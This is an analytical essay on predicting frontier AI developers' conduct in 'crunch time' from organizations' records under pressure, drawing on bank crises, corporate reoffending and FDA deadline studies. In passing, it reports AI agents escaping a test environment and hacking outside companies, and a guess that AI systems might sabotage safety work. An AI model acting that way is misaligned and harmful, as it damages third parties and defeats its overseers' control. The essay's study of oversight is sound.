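# Predicting how organizations behave in crunch time from their record under pressure

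## Crunch time and the record under pressure: the terms and the question

Crunch time is a short period in which an organization must make decisions with very large consequences while time, money or rivals push it towards the riskier choice. A space agency goes through one in the hours before a doubtful launch, and a bank does in the weeks of a financial panic. Outsiders who want to know what the organization will do cannot test it in advance. They usually have only its behaviour on earlier occasions, when less was at stake, and the question is how much they can infer from that record.

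A pressure episode is an earlier occasion when keeping to a safety rule or promise would have lost the organization money, time or position. The record is all known pressure episodes, including those in which nothing went wrong.

Suppose a coach company's drivers must stop after nine hours at the wheel. On most days the trips are short and the rule is easy to follow, so an observer learns little from a year of such days. A pressure episode occurs when a coach breaks down on a holiday weekend, sixty passengers are waiting, and the only driver on hand has already driven for eight and a half hours. If the company sends him out and he gets everybody home, the trip still belongs in the record, as does the weekend when the company paid for a hotel instead, though a count of crashes would include neither.

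### What the phrase means for AI

People who work on AI risk use "crunch time" for the period just before and during the arrival of AI systems that could do catastrophic harm. *Slowing AI*, an online essay, places it shortly before developers deploy the critical models. Ajeya Cotra, who then advised the grantmaker Open Philanthropy on AI, described it in more detail in an October 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. She said crunch time starts when AI has taken over nearly all of the research that produces better AI. Progress that people had expected to take ten or twenty years might then take a year or two, or even six months. In her default scenario, developers might have about twelve months between that point and systems powerful enough to escape human control.

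Some of this may already be under way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay arguing for slower development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

Delay is most valuable in this period because developers can do more with the time. Cotra described a plan to use the AI systems themselves for protective work, which she finds, more or less explicitly, in the public safety statements of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The systems would help to align their successors (make them reliably do what people intend), patch software before attackers find the holes, and prepare defences against new diseases. Before this period the systems are too weak to help much, and after it they are too powerful for anyone to control.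 Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 to study the dangers of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from current models. *Slowing AI* adds that developers can only do the extra work of making a dangerous model safe late on, since the model has to exist first.

For the same reason, a delay of a given length sets a developer back further. If AI squeezes ten years of progress into one, a developer that stops for a month while an equally advanced rival carries on falls behind by ten months of progress at the old pace. A leading developer can also use its lead only once, as *Slowing AI* points out, so pausing early leaves less room to pause later.

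The January 2023 essay *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* treats crunch time as a concentrated period of important decisions, then lists ways in which events might not fit that description. The decisions might come in several bursts, or the most important ones might already have been made. A period lasting a day would differ greatly from one lasting five years. Perhaps only one company would know that it had begun, or nobody would be sure. This gives forecasters a reason to predict what an organization will do under a given kind of pressure, rather than make the prediction depend on a single recognizable moment.

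Asked how the developers' plan was most likely to fail, Cotra guessed that the companies would not redirect much effort to safety, because their competitors would be pressing them hard and they had made no numerical commitments. She thought this a likelier cause of failure than technical difficulty. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might put only 100 of them on safety. She also thought it plausible that the AI systems would sabotage the work. This is one informed person's guess, but if she is even roughly right, the plan's success depends heavily on how a handful of companies behave.

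Those companies are the frontier AI developers, which train the most capable models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Two kinds of document make their conduct easier to follow than that of most firms. In a safety framework, a developer publishes which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In a system card, sometimes called a model card, it reports a particular model's abilities, tests and risks. An outsider can therefore compare what a developer said it would do with what it reports having done, at least where the framework is specific enough that the developer could break it. The developer writes both documents, which limits their value as evidence on their own.

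### Who would use a forecast

Regulators have the most obvious use for such a forecast. In September 2026 four leading American developers endorsed a possible pause, but Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that hardly anyone trusted them enough for quick action to follow. Officials and investors suspected that the companies wanted rules that would protect their lead. With a good forecast, a regulator could judge each developer separately, leaving some promises voluntary and writing into law those the developer would probably drop. It could also decide where to send its inspectors. Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside each developer with access like an employee's, and he compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Few people have the technical depth for this work, so it matters which company gets them first.

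Staff have to decide whether to stay. Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asked them to leave, though he granted that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, said he left partly because he thinks competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Both arguments depend on a forecast of how companies will act in crunch time. A safety researcher who expects her employer to listen to her then has a strong reason to stay. If she expects it to overrule her, she can achieve little by staying and would do better to leave, or to press for binding commitments while she still has leverage.

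Investors face a risk either way, because a company that holds back a model loses revenue and one that releases a dangerous model may have to answer for the damage. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will not slow its models' progress unilaterally, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to automate AI research. Someone buying the shares would like to know whether Anthropic would accept losses for safety in a crisis or decide it could not afford them. With a good forecast, the buyer could price the shares accordingly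 or ask for different safeguards in how the company makes decisions.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international way to slow development. The signers said competition from rivals made it impossible for any company to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

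In a strict prisoner's dilemma, played once, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so forecasting the other side's conduct doesn't change the best choice and only an outside enforcer helps. But a developer that wants a slowdown may prefer to slow down if its rival does too. Suppose, for illustration, that it gets 3 points if both slow down, 2 if it races while the rival slows, 1 if both race and 0 if it slows alone. If the rival slows with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. If slowing alone is instead worth −4, the threshold rises to five sixths. The best choice for such a developer therefore depends on its forecast, and the more it fears being left behind, the more confident it must be that its rival will slow down too.

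### Three rival expectations

If an organization gave way in its last pressure episode, one might expect any of three things next time. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), in *This Time Is the Same*, compare much the same three possibilities for American banks in two financial crises.

Organizations may repeat their past behavior because whatever made them give way under pressure (how they earn money, how fast they are growing, whom they promote) would be unprofitable or hard to change. Or they may learn, because a bad experience frightens the people in charge into changing the rules, the business or their appetite for risk. Or each crisis may be unique, with its own causes and its own people involved, in which case past conduct doesn't help predict what an organization will do in the next one.

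The predictions diverge once we account for how the first episode ended. The table compares the organization's chance of giving way again with the average for organizations of its kind.

| Expectation | It gave way and suffered for it | It gave way and got away with it |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations repeat themselves | Above average | Above average |
| Organizations learn from bad experience | Below average | No improvement, since nothing hurt |
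| Each crisis is unique | Average | Average |

The most useful cases are therefore the organizations that got hurt. Lucky escapes are much less use for separating repetition from learning, since neither view gives a reason to expect better behaviour afterwards. One organization giving way twice does not settle the question either. If 40% of organizations give way in any given crisis and every crisis is unique, then 40% of those that gave way last time will do so again by chance. Separating the views requires following a group of organizations, some that held and some that did not, into a second crisis. Even then, a second crisis so severe that every organization gives way would hide real differences between them. In a milder version of learning, an organization improves but remains worse than its peers. That would look like repetition in a comparison between organizations and like learning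 in a before-and-after comparison of one.

Vinit Desai and Peter Madsen studied organizations that launch satellites, rockets and shuttles. They concluded that these organizations learned more from failure than from success and retained the lessons longer, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* gives a reason to doubt the usual way of showing this. It applied the standard analysis to artificial data in which no learning took place and still found strong, significant "learning". With improved methods and real data on liver transplants, it found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

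Luck could produce such a result. Suppose a launch company loses three of its ten rockets by chance. If the three losses happen to come first, the other seven launches all succeed, and an analyst who compares the company with its own average sees a large improvement.

Organizations may still learn from disasters, but better results afterward are weak evidence that they did, so one should look for what the organization actually changed. There is also a gap between these studies and the question here, because an organization could learn to build a rocket that doesn't explode without learning to cancel a launch when the customer is furious.

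### Intentions, conduct and outcomes

Arguments about AI companies often go wrong because one person is talking about what the leaders intend, another about what the company does, and a third about how things turned out.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the leaders' warnings are sincere because they voiced the same fears when they had no AI company to promote, and often before they had entered the field. That is good evidence against the theory that they invented the danger to sell shares, but it is little help in predicting how their companies will behave. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine and still expects market incentives to shape what companies do with the technology. Bengio complains that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have often spoken of the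 risk but have not done enough about it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei answers by pointing to Anthropic's conduct, writing that the company has "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is at least the right kind of claim, because outsiders can check it against particular episodes.

An organization can also fall short of its commitments without anyone having lied or changed their mind. Cotra observed that any plan requiring a large corporation to change direction abruptly faces major obstacles, and her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pictured a company debating the change until it was too late. That could happen even if everyone in the debate wanted the safer course.

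Outcomes depend partly on luck, so they are an imperfect measure of conduct. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Anthropic had had no incident as severe, and Benton, who had just left its safety team, attributed that partly to luck. If he is right, the difference between the two labs' outcomes exaggerates the difference in their conduct. A good outcome can also hide a lapse, as when the coach company broke its rule and the tired driver still got everybody home.

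A record of pressure episodes can help predict conduct, and a forecast of conduct has to name an act and the conditions for it. "This developer takes safety seriously" is too vague to be proved wrong. A testable forecast would be that, if the developer's own tests show a dangerous ability that its framework says must stop a release, and a rival has just launched a better model, the developer will still hold its model back until it has fixed the problem.

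## Starting from how often organizations repeat themselves

A base rate is how often organizations of a given kind act in a given way, before a forecaster considers the details of a particular one. To forecast how an organization will behave in crunch time, she needs to know how often comparable organizations give way under pressure, and how much more often those that have given way before do it again. Banks supply the best evidence on repetition, because two crises nine years apart hit many of the same firms and stock prices provided a measure of the damage each time.

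### Banks in 1998 and 2007–08

Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. Investors who had borrowed to buy risky bonds had to sell them, prices fell in many markets at once, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost 44% of its capital in a month. Citigroup and Chase Manhattan lost about half their market value in two months. The crisis that began in 2007 was much worse but followed a similar course, with heavy losses on supposedly safe securities and then forced sales.

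Fahlenbrach and colleagues compared how 347 American financial firms, nearly all of them banks, fared in the crises of 1998 and 2007–2008. For 1998 they measured each firm's fall from its share price on 3 August to its lowest price of the year, which averaged 26%. For the later crisis they measured the annualized return from July 2007 to December 2008, which averaged −31%. The banks that fell furthest in 1998 should have done relatively well in the later crisis if banks learn from bad experience, and badly again if they repeat themselves (the business-model hypothesis).

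Bankers tended to say they had learned from past crises. "We learned a ton in '98," Lehman Brothers' chief executive said in March 2008, six months before the firm went bankrupt. Some did learn. A Goldman Sachs executive who remembered 1998 got permission in 2004 to make the firm less dependent on short-term loans.

Across the whole sample, though, the evidence favored the business-model hypothesis. For each percentage point of equity value a bank lost in 1998, it lost an additional 0.66 points a year, on average, in 2007–08. A bank that fell 40% in 1998 therefore lost about 13 points a year more in the later crisis than one that fell 20%. The link weakened but survived when Fahlenbrach and colleagues allowed for size, recent returns and leverage (a bank's assets relative to its shareholders' stake). It was then nearly as strong as the link between losses and leverage, a widely recognized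 risk factor.

Twenty-six of the firms, or 7.5%, failed by the end of 2009. Firms whose 1998 returns were one standard deviation (12.5 percentage points) lower were 5 percentage points more likely to fail. That is a large increase relative to 7.5%, but a bank with a 12.5% chance of failing still has a seven in eight chance of surviving.

Fifty-one of the 347 firms were in the worst-performing third in both crises, compared with about 39 expected if the two crises were unrelated. So a bank in the worst third in 1998 had a 44% chance of landing there again, against 33% by luck. The difference is real but fairly modest, though share prices move for many reasons, and that noise probably hides some of the persistence.

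Most of the effect came from the banks that did worst in 1998. After the same adjustments, the bottom fifth did 17 points worse in the later crisis than the top fifth, while the groups in between did not differ reliably from the top. The effect also appeared only among the larger half of the banks. The smaller half had fallen just as far in 1998, but their losses did not predict how they did in 2007–08. Large banks may have expected a government rescue and seen no need to change, or they may have been harder to change. If banks had been counting on a rescue, the effect should have been strongest among the very largest, but it was no stronger among those with assets above $50 billion.

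Keeping the same chief executive did not explain the repetition either. In 43% of the firms the same person held the job in 1998 and 2006, and the repetition was no stronger there than elsewhere. Firms that did badly in both crises relied more on short-term debt, which made up 18% of their liabilities in 2006, against 8.5% at other firms. Their leverage was also about 30% higher, and they had grown 70% faster in the three years before the later crisis. But controlling for short-term funding left the main result unchanged, and controlling for growth reduced it by only a quarter. In the version published in 2012, Fahlenbrach and colleagues attribute the rest to a lasting "risk culture" or other aspects of the business model, though these are partly labels for whatever they could not measure.

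For forecasting crunch time, the most useful test in "This Time Is the Same" may be a check that replaced bank returns in the 1998 crisis with returns from a calm stretch of 1997. The 1997 returns did not predict how banks performed in 2007–08. Losses in 1998 also failed to predict returns in the good years of 2005 and 2006. Whatever persisted in these banks was visible only in a crisis, which is a reason to give an organization's record under pressure much more weight than its good behaviour in ordinary times.

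These findings measure how badly banks fared in crises, not whether they chose to keep a safety rule. A bank may accept exposure to crises as a profitable bet, and Fahlenbrach and colleagues note that their results are consistent with banks serving their shareholders well. They also concede that some banks may have learned from the earlier crisis and bought assets that looked safer, but that did badly through bad luck. The study is good evidence that organizations keep the arrangements that make them fragile, but weaker evidence that a company that once put profit before safety will do so again.

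### Companies that break the law again

Law-breaking is closer to the choice that matters here, because a company often saves money by ignoring a pollution limit or a safety rule. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that each covered at least five years, and found that a small group of companies usually accounts for a large share of the offences. In one American study, Simpson and two co-authors tracked alleged accounting fraud, bribery, anticompetitive behaviour and environmental offences at 3,385 large companies from 1996 to 2013. Nearly 85% of the companies never or almost never offended, 12.5% offended occasionally, and 2.9% offended often, though less over time.

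Several studies found that earlier offences predict later ones. Baucus and Near (1991) explained illegal behaviour among large American firms better when they included prior violations in their model. Of the 88 firms in their study convicted between 1963 and 1981, 26 had more than one conviction, according to Kluin, Blokland and colleagues (2025) in *Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations*.

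Simpson and Koper (1992) asked whether punishment keeps corporations from reoffending. They followed 38 corporations that had faced serious antitrust charges between 1928 and 1981. Past guilty verdicts seemed to reduce reoffending, as did the change that made the offences felonies, but neither result was robust. A company's industry mattered much more, and the risk of reoffending was higher in the oil and car industries.

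It is harder to predict which company within an industry will offend. Hill and colleagues (1992) found only weak support for the usual predictors in a study of 174 large American companies. Kluin, Blokland and colleagues studied 567 Dutch chemical companies and found that the available facts about company and sector were only weakly related to the pattern of violations. If general characteristics predict so little, a company's own record is more useful.

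In a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, a company typically pays a fine and promises reforms, and it avoids conviction if it keeps to the agreement. *Soft on Corporate Crime* (Claypool, 2019), a report from the campaign group Public Citizen, found 38 companies that faced new federal criminal action after making such a deal with American prosecutors, and concluded that the deals do not prevent reoffending. But the report started with the repeat offenders, so its count does not show how common reoffending was. The 38 companies held 78 of the 535 agreements made since 1992. If each of the other 457 went to a different company, about 8% of the companies repeated. The true share could be higher, because some of the rest had settled only recently and others may have reoffended without anyone noticing.

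Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, counted 212 criminal settlements by listed American companies between 2001 and 2018. Twenty-two companies, about 12% of those involved, had more than one. Most companies that settled did not settle again in that period, but they were far more likely to do so than a typical listed company was to settle at all, since there were only about twelve settlements a year among several thousand listed companies. Size explains part of the gap, because prosecuted companies are larger than others and have more employees who might break the law.

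The share of repeat offenders depends heavily on what one counts. Edwin Sutherland found in 1949 that nearly all of the 70 largest American non-financial companies had broken the law repeatedly. *Exploring corporate violations through public data* (Oberheim, Davies and colleagues, 2025) reports that Burns and colleagues (2024) found the same of 50 top Fortune 500 companies within only five years.

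| Study | Companies | What counts as repeating | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutherland | 70 largest US non-financial companies, over about 45 years | More than one official sanction | 97% |
| Burns and colleagues | 50 top Fortune 500 companies, over five years | Repeated violations of any kind | 100% |
| Baucus and Near | 88 large US companies with a conviction, 1963–81 | More than one conviction | 30% |
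| Shirley | About 184 listed US companies with a criminal settlement, 2001–18 | Another criminal settlement | 12% |
| Claypool | About 495 companies with a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, 1992–2019 | Later federal criminal action | 8% |

In workplace safety, Simpson and Schell (2009) found that companies with more past violations had more later ones than other companies did, but that the same companies had fewer violations as the years passed. Someone choosing between two companies should still prefer the one with the cleaner record, even though the other may be improving.

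Improvement in one area may not carry over to another. Shirley found that companies with deferred or non-prosecution agreements were less likely to face prosecution again, but more likely to break federal, state and local regulations. She cites Gallo and colleagues (2023), who found that companies under an independent monitor committed fewer violations during the probation period and more after it ended. Prosecutors do not choose at random who gets which deal, so the agreements may not have caused these differences, but a company's good conduct under close supervision is still a poor guide to how it will behave without it.

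### A pledge and a pandemic

Companies also make promises before they come under pressure. In August 2019 nearly 200 members of the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, pledged to lead their companies "for the benefit of all stakeholders", including employees (Marketplace, 2020). Within seven months the pandemic had made it expensive to keep staff on.

Researchers from the consultancy KKS Advisors and a group called Test of Corporate Purpose found that the signers did no better than other S&P 500 companies on more than a dozen measures, including job security, employee safety and labour practices, according to Good Morning America. Tyler Wry of the Wharton School found that, early in the pandemic, layoffs were more common among signers than among other large companies, Penn Today reported.

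In the pledge's favor, JUST Capital, a nonprofit that rates companies, found that signers were 1.8 times as likely as their peers to disclose special arrangements for customers and 1.7 times as likely to disclose donations to community relief. Disclosing a donation is much cheaper than keeping thousands of people on the payroll, so these findings add little support for using the pledge to predict how companies treat workers.

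The Office of Senator Warren (2020) wrote that the signers had clearly not kept their commitments. That claim is somewhat stronger than the comparisons support, because a company may have cut more jobs only because the pandemic hit its industry harder. The pledge was also too vague for anyone to say exactly when a company had broken it. A forecaster needs only the narrower finding that signing gave no reason to expect better treatment of workers. A promise that names an act and a threshold might predict behavior better, but the Roundtable's pledge is not evidence either way.

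### Missing failures and extra inspections

Organizations that collapse drop out of the sample. Suppose 100 companies give way in one crisis and 20 of them collapse before the next. Of the 80 survivors, 32 give way again, so a researcher reports a repeat rate of 40%. If 15 of the 20 collapsed companies would also have given way again, the rate for all 100 would have been 47%.

The bank study included only firms that existed in both 1998 and 2006, so it probably understates repetition, though takeovers remove healthy banks as well as weak ones. Mergers also make it unclear whose record is being measured. According to the law firm Hausfeld, the competition scholar John Connor counts a company's cartel offence against whoever later buys it, so by his definition a company can become a repeat offender by making an acquisition.

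Watching known offenders more closely has the opposite effect. Two factories might each break a rule twenty times a year, with inspectors catching one breach in ten. If the inspectors happen to notice the breaches at one factory first and start visiting it three times as often, they will catch six a year there and two at the other. The first factory's record will then look three times as bad, although both factories behave identically.

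Inspectors who find a serious violation go back to see whether the company has fixed it, and Kluin and colleagues point out that the inspectors may find more violations on the second visit. Prosecutors also treat known offenders differently. Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, told them to consider the full range of a company's earlier misconduct when deciding how to resolve a case.

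The Dutch chemical data are less vulnerable, because inspectors visit most of the companies at least every three years. Yet 11% of these companies committed a third of the violations, so extra attention is unlikely to explain all of the concentration. Lund and Sarin note in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (2021) that the United States government does not measure corporate crime rates, so nobody can say how much extra attention explains there. The two distortions push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

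### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes her base rate. Any organization belongs to many groups. A frontier AI developer could be classed as a large American company, a fast-growing firm that depends on outside money, a business with a hazardous product, or a company that has published promises about safety. The base rate could differ between these groups.

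The best reference class matches both the act and the pressure. For forecasting whether a developer will hold back a model that has failed its own safety tests while a rival is ahead, the class would be companies whose own tests indicated they should stop when stopping was expensive. None of the studies above provides such a class. The bank study covers the pressure but not the act, the crime studies count violations whether or not the company was under pressure, and the Roundtable comparison provides a real test, but of a very vague promise. The studies are useful as rough limits on what to expect.

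The rate of rule-breaking should be per episode. A company that keeps its rules in 90% of pressure episodes has about a 61% chance of breaking them at least twice in twenty episodes, which would make it a repeat offender in a study like Sutherland's. But the right forecast for its next episode is still a 10% chance of breaking them. The reference class therefore has to include episodes in which companies kept their rules, which are harder to find because they rarely make the news.

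A narrow reference class resembles the organization more closely but contains fewer cases. If four out of ten companies gave way under pressure, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%. With forty out of a hundred, the range shrinks to about 30% to 50%. It makes sense to start with a broad class and narrow it only by features shown to matter, such as industry or size, as long as enough cases remain.

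Forecasters can easily choose the reference class that gives the answer they want. A company's defenders will compare it with other firms that publish safety rules, and its critics with other firms in a race. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down her class before she looks up the rate, or by using both classes and reporting the difference between the two rates.

Suppose she estimates that 40% of comparable companies would give way, then learns that this one has done so before. A shift of the size seen among the banks would raise her estimate to about 50%. She would need to know much more about that earlier episode to go as high as 80%.

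## Identifying the pressure: money, competition and deadlines

To find past cases that match the coming one, a forecaster has to know what kind of pressure the organization will face. It may be short of money, losing customers to a rival or running out of time. Any of these can lead it to take a risk it would otherwise avoid, but they tend to weaken different protections, and researchers have measured some pressures much better than others.

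### Money

A company short of cash can save on safety for a long time before anyone gets hurt. It can put off replacing worn parts, shorten training, or keep running a machine that should be stopped for repair. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, explain that safety spending is easy to cut because it pays off slowly, through fewer stoppages and lawsuits, and because serious accidents are so rare that a manager struggles to show the money prevented one.

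Outsiders seldom notice cuts in safety spending because companies do not generally track it. Inspection records can even make riskier firms look safer. In a small earlier study, Filer and Golbe (2003) found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that such firms may save money in ways that raise the risk of injury without breaking any rule an inspector checks.

They counted injuries instead, using a government survey of 25,380 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009, and matched each workplace to the accounts of the company that owned it. There were 2,251 such companies. The average workplace had about 41 injuries a year per 1,000 employees.

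They first compared each workplace's injury rates in years when its parent company owed more and years when it owed less, allowing for industry and state trends. When debt was higher by 22% of the company's assets (one standard deviation), the injury rate the following year was 5.6% higher, or roughly two more injuries per 1,000 employees. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. Future debt did not predict injuries, which makes it less likely that the accidents were causing the debt.

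Debt might still rise for reasons that also make work more dangerous, such as rapid expansion. So Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unconnected with safety, and found three:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, a windfall for those that had profits abroad.
- In 2007 credit markets froze, which hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
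- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008 and then fell back, which changed how much cash oil producers could spend on their other businesses.

For each event, the researchers paired exposed workplaces with similar unexposed ones. Suppose injuries fall from 40 to 37 per 1,000 at workplaces whose owners received the tax windfall, and from 40 to 39 at the paired workplaces. The estimated effect of the windfall is then a reduction of two per 1,000, because injuries would probably have fallen by one without it.

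In all three comparisons, injuries fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation change in yearly cash flow, about 15% of a company's assets, would shift the injury rate by 8% to 12%, or three to five injuries per 1,000 employees. The tax windfall and the credit freeze were each only about 30% as large as that change in cash flow, so their effects were about 2% to 4%.

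The oil comparison uses 150 workplaces at 19 companies. The workplaces exposed to the credit freeze already differed from the others in industry and injury trends. But exposure to one event was almost unrelated to exposure to the other two, so a competing explanation would have to account for each of the three results separately. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite earlier airline studies by Rose (1990) and Dionne and colleagues (1997), which found serious accidents more likely where profit margins were thinner.

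A company can feel short of money without being poor. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) studied 868 companies. According to the public-health blog The Pump Handle, those whose profits only just met or slightly beat stock analysts' forecasts had an injury rate about 12% higher than the others, with one employee in 24 hurt in a year compared with one in 27.

The others included companies that missed their forecasts badly, so the pressure seems to peak when a small saving decides whether a company reaches its target. A company certain to miss has less to gain from skipping maintenance.

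The effect was weaker where injuries could cost the company more or where someone could resist the cuts. Among companies that just met their forecasts, injury rates were about 6.4% lower where unions had a larger presence, and 4.8% lower in states where insurance for injured workers cost more. Companies with more government business, which can lose contracts over a bad safety record, also had fewer injuries. When judging an old episode, it is therefore worth finding out who could have penalized the organization for giving in to pressure, and whether they will still be there next time.

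### Competition

An organization that follows a rule can lose customers to a nearby rival that doesn't. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied this using 28 million vehicle-emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass even if their emissions are too high. Where the law limits the price of a test, leniency is one of the few ways a station can compete for those drivers.

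Stations with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New stations also used leniency to enter the market.

When vehicle emissions testing stations are under pressure to keep customers, the first thing to slip is the strictness of the test. Nobody present has a reason to report it, because the driver gets a certificate and the station keeps a customer. The people who breathe the exhaust never hear about it. A single improper pass looks just like an honest one, so the pattern only appears when someone compares thousands of stations.

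The study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in other industries. Stations do not open at random, so neighbourhoods with many stations may differ in other ways that affect pass rates, although the finding that stations lose customers they fail fits the competition explanation well. Competition could improve safety where customers bear the danger and can judge it in advance. Few passengers, for example, would switch to an airline because it skipped inspections. Emissions testing is close to the worst case, in which the customer wants the rule broken and strangers suffer the harm.

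A forecaster can sort past episodes that all look like "competition" by what customers wanted and what rivals offered. If customers wanted a product kept safe, a company that refused to weaken it was probably protecting its sales. Competition tested the company's commitment to safety only if customers preferred a riskier version and could buy it elsewhere.

### Deadlines

In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained the right to charge drug companies fees, and in exchange it accepted deadlines for reviewing their drugs. It had six months to review priority drugs, which promised an important advance, and twelve months for most others, reduced to ten after 1997. If the FDA kept missing these deadlines, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its staff.

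The deadlines changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in a given month. For priority drugs, the chance in the sixth month was about eight times as high as in the fourth and nearly twelve times as high as in the eighth, a peak that did not exist before the deadlines.

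Under a deadline, the work an organization leaves until last is most at risk. The FDA settles the warnings on a drug's label and consults outside experts near the end of its review. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried that they were rushing to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that fewer drugs went before an expert committee once the deadlines applied. Drugs approved just before the deadline seemed especially likely to skip the committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

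Agency officials have a strong reason to meet a deadline even when the work is rushed, because everyone can see a missed deadline, while a rushed warning label may not harm anyone for years. Even then, nobody can say whether another month would have helped.

#### The dispute over the FDA's deadlines

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked for drugs that were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. This happened to 14% of the 97 drugs approved within two months of the deadline and 3% of the 216 others, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). The FDA replied that its own records showed different approval times. Its head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would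 not approve a drug before it was ready.

That summer Carpenter published a correction. He admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings and said the FDA had missed many itself. The new rates were 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The rate was still higher near the deadline, but by a factor of three instead of about four and a half.

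These percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If five of the 13 had been approved at some other time, the rates would have been about 10% and 7%. With so few cases, disagreement over approval dates can substantially change the comparison.

In their 2012 analysis of 337 drugs, Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status and the company's experience. They found that drugs approved just before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the true effects could be small or very large.

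Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis contained clear errors and ignored obvious alternative explanations. After they cleaned the data and added other plausible causes, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

FDA staff then tried again with the agency's internal records. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors*, Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues (2017) examined 219 drugs that companies had submitted from late 1997 onward and launched before 2010. By July 2016 there had been 11 safety withdrawals and 30 new boxed warnings. The time between a drug's approval and the FDA's deadline did not predict either outcome.

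Priority drugs were about three and a half times as likely as other drugs to receive a new boxed warning. Mezher (2017) explained in *FDA Officials: Priority Review Drugs Have Higher Likelihood of Getting Boxed Warning After Approval* that these drugs treat more serious conditions, so doctors and regulators accept more risk. This cannot fully explain the findings of Carpenter and colleagues, who had already adjusted for priority status.

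The FDA's staff had better records and followed the drugs for longer. They were also defending their employer, and their 2017 sample left out the first five years of deadlines. A study of 219 drugs could easily miss a moderate effect. The finding that deadlines bunch approvals just before the date still stands. Whether those approvals were more dangerous is unsettled, and the original figures of 14% and 3% are not established.

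#### Deadlines nobody set

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found similar bunching where there was no official deadline. Across drug regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia, 18.6% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea.

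Cohen and colleagues think drug approvals surge in December because regulators want to finish pending work. The surge was larger when the regulator had approved few drugs earlier in the year. An official quota would not explain it, because the FDA counts its approvals over a year that ends in September.

Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of harm, including hospitalizations and deaths, especially the drugs from the busiest Decembers. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the December drugs were more complicated, or that companies had timed their applications to get an easier review. Reports of harm are a rough measure, since popular drugs get more of them. Even so, the pattern is useful evidence that rushing does damage, because it does not depend on the disputed FDA deadline data.

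A forecaster should look beyond the dates an organization has announced, because people may feel pressure to finish before a holiday, a conference or the end of a quarter even if no one has ordered them to.

### Success as a source of pressure

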